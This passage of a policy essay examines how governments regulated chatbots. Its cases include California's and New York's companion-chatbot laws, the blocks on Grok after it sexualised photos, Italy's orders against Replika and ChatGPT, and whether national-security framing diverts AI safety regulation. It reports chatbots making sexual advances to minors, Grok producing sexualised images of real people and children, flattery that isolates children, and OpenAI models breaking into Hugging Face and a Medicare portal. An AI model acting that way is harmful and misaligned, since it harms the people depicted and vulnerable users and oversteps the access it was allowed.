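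The law has two weak points. Its extra protections for children apply only when the operator knows a user is a child, so a company that never asks a user's age has fewer duties. The law also may not cover ChatGPT. It applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT is probably covered, because many people confide in it, but OpenAI could argue that it is mainly a work tool.

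A second law, named after Adam Raine, addresses both problems more directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported. Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children* lists its main requirements:

- Operators must estimate users' ages, using an age signal that another California law requires.
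- They must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and submit to independent audits.
- Only a parent can change a child's default settings, which include time limits and limits on what the chatbot remembers.
- If a child makes a credible threat of imminent self-harm, the operator must tell a parent.
- Operators are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family.

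OpenAI supported the law. A large company can more easily accept a rule that binds every competitor than a court order against itself alone, and OpenAI had already introduced parental controls. The requirement to tell parents is the most likely to backfire, since a teenager who is afraid of a parent may stop confiding in anyone. The rule against flattery may be hard to enforce because no clear line separates flattery from encouragement.

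Other states are going further. In June 2026 New York's legislature unanimously passed a bill to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against such bans and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. She counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and fears a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute that takes money from technology companies, but her point about documented harms is sound.

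### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 users of X, Elon Musk's social network, discovered that its chatbot Grok would edit almost any photo posted there. They asked it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok published the results under the original posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the totals are rough. Most of the people harmed were not Grok users and could not avoid the harm by staying away from it.

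Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called fake sexual images a violation of human rights, dignity and citizens' security online. She was talking about the security of private people, so her claim differs from the security claims governments made about DeepSeek. Malaysia's regulator said it had written to X and xAI twice and that their answers relied too much on victims to report the images.

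These are clear cases of governments restricting a foreign AI service without framing it as a security issue. The restrictions applied to the whole public, unlike the device rules against DeepSeek, and they were short. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

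After the fix, Grok still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts from Reuters reporters, even when they told it that the person had not consented. The two governments may have accepted the company's word too soon, or may have cared mainly about the public pictures on X, which did become less common.

Indonesia and Malaysia could act quickly because their regulators routinely block websites, including pornography and gambling sites. But a government that can block a chatbot within days over sexual images can do the same over political criticism.

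European authorities opened investigations instead. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began one on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission followed on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6%. Both laws already required X to assess and reduce such risks. Britain also brought into force an offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered xAI to stop producing and distributing such material.

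US federal agencies kept buying Grok. In September 2025 the General Services Administration agreed to offer it to every agency for 42 cents over 18 months, and the Pentagon had a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. On 12 January 2026, as Ofcom opened its case, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks. Campaign groups asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok. But in February xAI reached a deal for Grok to be used on classified systems, in the same week that Hegseth threatened Anthropic for refusing to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.

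The Pentagon therefore kept the supplier whose product had made sexual images of children and excluded the one that refused a contract term. It judged suppliers by whether they would do what it asked, and an analyst summarising reports with Grok doesn't put anyone's photo at risk, so the choice is less bad than it looks. A buyer could still reasonably have asked whether a company so careless about one product would be careful with another.

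### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and Replika

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, had used a similar method three years earlier. A chatbot can't work without processing what people type, so an order to stop processing Italians' data in effect bans it from Italy.

The first target was Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, made by the San Francisco company Luka. In January 2023 journalists reported that it had made unwanted sexual advances to users. The Garante found that Replika gave sexual replies unsuitable for children, had no real age check, and did nothing even when a user said they were a minor. On 2 February the regulator ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. In June the regulator agreed to lift the order if Luka added an age gate, stopped children from trying again with a different birth date, and rewrote its privacy notice.

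After Luka's product returned under conditions, the Garante checked the result and found that the age controls were still deficient. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia had less time to carry out such checks.

Changing the product also upset some adults. Around the time of the Italian order, Luka cut back erotic conversation for Replika users everywhere. People who had spent years with a Replika companion described the change as a bereavement, and in March 2023 the company restored the feature for those who had joined before February. A redesign is usually milder than a ban, but it can affect users almost as much when they are attached to the product.

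The Garante issued the ChatGPT order on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had not explained what it did with personal data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. On 11 April the regulator said OpenAI could restore the service if it explained its use of data, let people object to training on their data and get false statements about themselves deleted, and asked users' ages. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, with stronger age checks planned for later.

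OpenAI appealed the €15 million fine of December 2024, and a Rome court annulled it in March 2026. It was the four-week suspension that changed ChatGPT, because it gave OpenAI a reason to act immediately and a list of changes to make.

### Removal, redesign or damages

| Harm and place | First public report | First binding measure | Time between | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Press reports, Jan 2023 | 2 Feb 2023 | About 3 weeks | Removal until fixed |
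| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 Mar 2023 | 30 Mar 2023 | 10 days | Removal until fixed |
| Grok images, Indonesia | Late Dec 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 | About 2 weeks | Removal until fixed |
| Companion chatbots, New York | Garcia lawsuit, 22 Oct 2024 | 5 Nov 2025 | Just over a year | Redesign duty |
| Companion chatbots, California | Garcia lawsuit, 22 Oct 2024 | 1 Jan 2026 | 14 months | Redesign duty and damages |
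| Chatbots and minors, California's second law | Raine lawsuit, Aug 2025 | Signed 10 Sept 2026 | Just over a year | Redesign duty and damages |
| Companion chatbots, US Congress | Garcia lawsuit, 22 Oct 2024 | None by 9 Oct 2026 | Nearly 2 years so far | None |

How long the response took depends on the starting date. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. New York acted 31 months after that report.

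Fixing the product suits most of these harms better than a permanent ban, because the company can change what causes them. X could stop Grok from undressing people in photos, and Character.AI could check users' ages. DeepSeek can't do anything comparable about the security complaint, since it can't stop being subject to Chinese law. A fix also protects people whom a ban would miss. Indonesia's block kept Indonesians from using Grok, but only a change to Grok itself could protect an Indonesian woman if someone in another country gave it her photo.

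Banning a single service tends to move its users to others, as when Americans who expected to lose TikTok signed up for RedNote. A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can switch to another companion app the same day, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. A legal duty that covers every companion chatbot avoids this problem if the state can enforce it against small and foreign companies.

The argument fails when the harmful function is the whole product. Some apps exist only to make nude pictures out of ordinary photos, so removing that function would leave no product. Italy's regulator ordered one of them, Clothoff, to stop processing Italians' data in October 2025. Companion chatbots for children are a harder case. Supporters of New York's bill could argue that a chatbot designed to create emotional dependence is unfit for children whatever warnings it carries. If they are right, the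 fix is to remove it for children. Character.AI reached a similar conclusion about its own open-ended chats.

Removal can also be a way to get a service redesigned. Italy and Malaysia each used a block to obtain changes, then lifted it. A company with no temporary ban to fear can keep promising improvements for years. Damages might help because they make the harm expensive for the company, but the payments come long after the injury and only to people who sue. A company can also run out of money, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. The families who sued it had Google as a second defendant, but most plaintiffs against a small app company would not have one like that.

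Little is known yet about how well these redesigns work. From July 2027, California will require companion-chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts will show whether the safeguards are triggered, but not whether the users got help.

### Where "inaction" is accurate

Congress is the best example of inaction, though its members have proposed bills. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots and "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children online, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Several senators thought that standard too weak and wanted a "duty of care" that would require platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Free-speech groups objected to both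 versions.

Senators have sponsored bipartisan bills on chatbots and children's safety (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026) and on companion chatbots (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals, including measures on chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). By 9 October the House and Senate had still not agreed (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

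The members of Congress who failed to agree mostly accepted that chatbots can harm children, but they disagreed about how strong the duty should be and whether states could go further. Congress moved faster on a declared security threat in 2024, when it passed the law on TikTok's ownership about seven weeks after its introduction. But security bills don't always pass quickly. Congress didn't legislate on DeepSeek until December 2025, and then only for certain government systems.

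The Federal Trade Commission has done more than Congress, but it has only required companies to answer questions. On 11 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids*, 2025), it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, make money from users' attention, and limit use by children. FTC (2025) described this as a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, spoke of both children's safety and America's place as a global leader in AI.

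All seven companies were American, so they did not include MiniMax, the Chinese maker of the popular companion app Talkie. Texas had put MiniMax on its list of prohibited technologies, but that list protects state devices and does not address harm to teenagers in Texas.

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is a partial exception to federal inaction. The law made it a crime to publish intimate pictures of real people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress passed it before anyone misused Grok in this way. The Act covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it.

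US states have acted, contrary to the claim of inaction. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as stepping in where Congress has not, and New York and California had binding rules within 14 months of the first American lawsuit. Italy acted within weeks in 2023, before most governments had any policy on chatbots. In the British and European investigations of Grok, duties already existed, and the open question was whether regulators would punish a breach.

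Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia acted about as fast as the governments that removed DeepSeek from official devices, and did so to protect the whole public. Their regulators could suspend a service first and negotiate afterwards. No American agency has that power over an American consumer chatbot, which explains the federal delay better than the absence of a security claim does. A Chinese chatbot that hurt American teenagers could therefore be out of the market sooner than an American one, because the ICTS rules apply only to suppliers tied to a foreign adversary.

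## Does security framing draw regulation away from safety and misuse?

Congress passed a law in 2024 to force TikTok's sale while a bill on children's online safety stalled, and by late 2026 it had still passed no law on companion chatbots. The focus on security may have contributed to this inaction, if officials who concentrate on foreign threats neglect the harm that American services do to Americans. But Congress might not have regulated chatbots anyway, because companies, free-speech groups and the White House objected for their own reasons.

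Security framing could divert regulation in four ways:

- Committees have limited time, and while they hold a hearing on DeepSeek they aren't holding one on chatbots and suicide.
- A testing body told to concentrate on security may stop looking at other harms, such as discrimination.
- After a ban, voters and officials may feel that the government has dealt with dangerous AI, although the ban covers one company's products.
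- Opponents of domestic rules can argue that regulating American companies helps China win the AI race.

Security concerns could also draw regulation toward safety and misuse. A government that dislikes regulation may refuse to test AI models for consumer protection but agree to test them for national security. Once it has testers and access to unreleased models, it can look for other dangers too.

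### What the safety institutes dropped

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that its work "won't change".

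Kyle was mostly right. The institute's original aims already covered the risks of people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons and of losing control of a very powerful system (Meyer, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, 2025). But its founding plan also included evaluating AI's effects on society, so the new remit was somewhat narrower. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias in other programmes, such as a competition that funds ways to make AI fairer (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Those programmes probably have less access to unreleased models than the institute does.

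The institute also set up a new team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. These crimes harm private people, so the British use of "security" covers some of the harms that concern a consumer regulator. Kyle promised that the institute would test models "wherever they come from", and it has since tested American models as well as Kimi K3.

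Critics feared that its priorities would drift. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected to the partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory because it thought the government was turning towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

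The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Lutnick therefore thought security language had produced too much regulation, whereas the diversion argument is that it produces too little.

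Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI. He also told the institute, which was founded to study the dangers of AI, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025) interprets the new name as a turn from public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. That turn explains Lutnick's statement better than security framing does, though he made both security and competition arguments.

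CAISI still tests American models. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release, according to the compliance blog Tech Jacks Solutions. But it has no legal power to delay a release or publish what it finds, and businesses that buy the models don't receive the results. A member of Congress who relied on its published assessments of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and K3 would learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones. This has an innocent explanation, because CAISI can download Chinese weights without permission, while an American company that disliked the publicity could stop sharing its models.

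### The China argument against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He first argued that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

But his specific complaints were that 50 sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders, and that some make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. His example of bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he thought might force models to give false answers. The word "adversaries" appears once in the order, and "China" doesn't appear at all.

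Trump's order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny those states part of their federal broadband money, and told other agencies to consider withholding grants. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and required the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changing a model's truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception.

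The order only partly protected state child-safety laws. Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws and told them to exempt child-safety laws. That exemption doesn't apply to the task force or the funding conditions, so under the order's wording the government could still sue over a state chatbot law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in a lawsuit against the Colorado law, but that case concerned discrimination. States kept passing chatbot laws, and California passed its second nine months after the order.

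The order shows that officials use the race with China as an argument against domestic rules, but it is weaker evidence that the argument made a difference. Trump had already ordered the removal of "barriers" to American AI in his first week back in office, and AI companies had commercial reasons to prefer one national rule. The argument had also failed in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Supporters had argued that America needed the proposal to beat China.

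The race argument also differs from the case against DeepSeek, because it includes no claim that a foreign service is dangerous. An official can want Chinese chatbots kept off government phones and also want strict rules for American chatbots, without contradiction. Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed a broad cut-off of Chinese AI, also introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

### How fear of hacking led to a testing framework

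In 2026, security concerns pushed the same administration towards more oversight. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate in which some officials feared that advanced models would greatly accelerate cyberattacks. According to Tech Policy Press, some compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

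Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). On 2 June he signed a revised order that gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, instead of the 90 days first proposed (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The argument about America's lead weakened a safety measure more clearly here than in the case of the state laws, because officials had already proposed a longer review period and then shortened it.

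Under the new system set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of how well models can hack and decides which are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. Those partners get the model early so that they can better secure critical infrastructure. Developers can decline to take part, and the order doesn't allow officials to turn the scheme into compulsory licensing.

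The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release. That gives too little weight to CAISI's agreements, though two of them dated from the Biden administration. The order also gave the NSA a central role, whereas CAISI does unclassified work.

On 4 August officials showed companies the framework. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in a review. Models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

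Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, so only the companies it invited would know the rules. The AI Now Institute saw a real change in an administration that had favoured light regulation to help companies compete with China, but it also criticised the secrecy. Such secrecy is a drawback of using a security argument to get safety tests. The government has good reason not to publish the hacking benchmarks, which could help attackers or let companies train for the test, but that reason doesn't apply to basic information such as which models it has reviewed.

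### Why the framework leaves out open models

The framework exempts open models and specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. The White House gave no public reason for the exemption, but people who followed the talks suggested possible reasons in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, pointed out that the review relies on companies cooperating before release, so it "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

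Hoefer's point explains why Chinese open models are exempt, but not why American ones are. An American company could hand over an open model for 30 days before publishing its weights, and the review would matter more than for a closed model because the company can't withdraw the weights afterwards. Chan's explanation fits the exemption of American models better. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could boost Chinese open-source developers. Officials may have had similar doubts. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models to the framework.

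The framework also would not have stopped the break-ins by American AI agents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal while the company was using them internally, so a review just before release would have come too late. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) noted that the framework followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, but Trump had signed the underlying order before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The benchmarks also do not measure harm to users. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts poses no cyber threat, so the NSA would have no reason to flag it.

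### What held up safety bills in Congress

In Congress, security and safety have appeared in the same bills. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan justified it by citing threats to both national security and safety (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would require reports and outside audits from the developers of the most advanced models and protect whistleblowers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would also override some state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

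On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill from the same project, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by licensed outside verifiers, according to BillTrack50. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The company could then demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

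This resembles the emergency powers that officials use against foreign suppliers, but it would apply to American companies. It would give the company a better chance to reply than FASCSA does, because a supplier excluded under that law has to go straight to an appeals court. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on catastrophic risks from frontier models but leave states their powers over consumer protection and children. The Hugging Face break-in, a security incident, strengthened the case for a safety rule, and one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, then wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

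None of this became law before the November elections. In early September the FRONTIER Act was still pending in a House committee (LegiScan (2026), *US HB9925*). By 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, a few members were still trying to pass AI safety legislation in mid-September (Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, said their talks on a safety bill were at a standstill, which Cruz blamed on the lack of agreement between the parties (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

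Security legislation does not seem to have crowded out these bills, since the bill to remove DeepSeek from federal devices had itself waited a year without passing. The AI measure most likely to pass before the elections concerned household electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Every AI bill was short of time, but disagreement about what the rules should be seems to have mattered more.

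The China argument could still affect the result through the president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the newly elected Congress to want heavier regulation, but points out that any bill must survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that welcomes this. Trump justifies light regulation partly by citing competition with other countries, so a veto on those grounds would be a better example of security framing diverting regulation from safety and misuse than anything in the congressional calendar.

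Elsewhere, governments have pursued both aims at once. Australia removed DeepSeek from official systems and later planned binding duties for the developers of advanced models. In the European Union, mostly separate bodies handle security and safety, so work on one need not take officials away from the other. National security agencies issue warnings such as the Czech one, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and national market regulators enforce most of the rest. Concern about competitiveness can still weaken European rules without any security claim. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly to help European companies compete.

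### How could researchers measure diversion?

In official language, regulation seems to be linked more with risk than with adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted how often themes appeared together in 25 American texts. Passages about regulation overlapped with passages about risk 66 times but with passages about adversaries only once. Passages about militarization overlapped with passages about adversaries 18 times. Risk is a much more common theme, but the pattern remains after allowing for that. About 6% of the risk passages also concerned regulation, compared with 0.4% of the adversary passages. About 2% of the risk passages also concerned militarization, compared with 7% of the adversary passages.

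Officials who describe AI as a general risk tend to discuss rules, while those who describe an enemy tend to discuss military responses. The British institute, which kept a broad idea of risk, fits this pattern. But like the study of arguments for banning TikTok, this research analyses what people say. It can't show whether officials who talked about adversaries would otherwise have written rules for chatbots, because different agencies have different jobs and would use different words anyway.

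Randomly assigning people to hear different arguments can show whether an argument changes their views. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this with 2,000 Americans, using different messages about an AI race with China. They then asked about military investment and cooperation with China, but not about consumer protection.

A similar experiment could test whether a ban makes people think the problem is solved, which official records rarely show. One group would read that the government had removed DeepSeek from its systems, and a second group would not. Everyone would then read about an American chatbot accused of harming a teenager, and say whether they supported a safety law for all chatbots and whether the government was already dealing with dangerous AI. The usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 45% would require about 1,570 people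 in each group. The experiment would measure voters' opinions, and legislators may behave differently.

Policy databases record what governments did, but researchers would have to recode the entries before counting them. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) files the FRONTIER Act under "Design and testing standards", and Digital Policy Alert (2025) files Trump's order against state AI laws under the same heading. A simple count by policy area would therefore group an order against regulation with safety measures. The AGORA database labels documents by the risks they address and the methods they use, which is closer to what researchers need. But a second editor had not yet checked the labels on AGORA's entry *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

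American states offer the best comparison, because only some of them restricted DeepSeek. New York did so in February 2025, and its law on companion chatbots took effect that November. Texas banned the app in January, and in June its governor signed a law against AI systems intended to encourage self-harm. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, banned DeepSeek in February and vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March. Virginia is weak evidence of diversion, though, because Youngkin objected that the bill would reduce jobs and investment, and he would probably have vetoed it even without the DeepSeek ban.

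To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to estimate each bill's chances of passing as they stood before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025. They could use the party in control, the number of sponsors, earlier votes and the governor's known views. Diversion should show up among bills that had good prospects, because hopeless bills fail either way.

| Evidence | If security framing diverts regulation | If the rules were never going to pass | If security concern helps safety rules |
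|---|---|---|---|
| Bills with good prospects, in states that restricted DeepSeek | Pass less often than in other states | Pass about as often | Pass more often |
| Bills with poor prospects, in the same states | Fail | Fail | Some pass |
| People who read about a DeepSeek ban | Less support for rules on all chatbots | No change | More support |

Governors chose whether to restrict DeepSeek, so states that did would differ from states that didn't in other ways too. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing states controlled by the same party, though that would leave few cases. Congress is harder to study because it has no comparison group. The closest substitute would be to compare House committees before and after a surprise such as K3's release. If security framing draws attention away from safety, hearing time on safety should fall more in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which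 handles both Chinese apps and children's online safety, than in a committee that handles only one of them.
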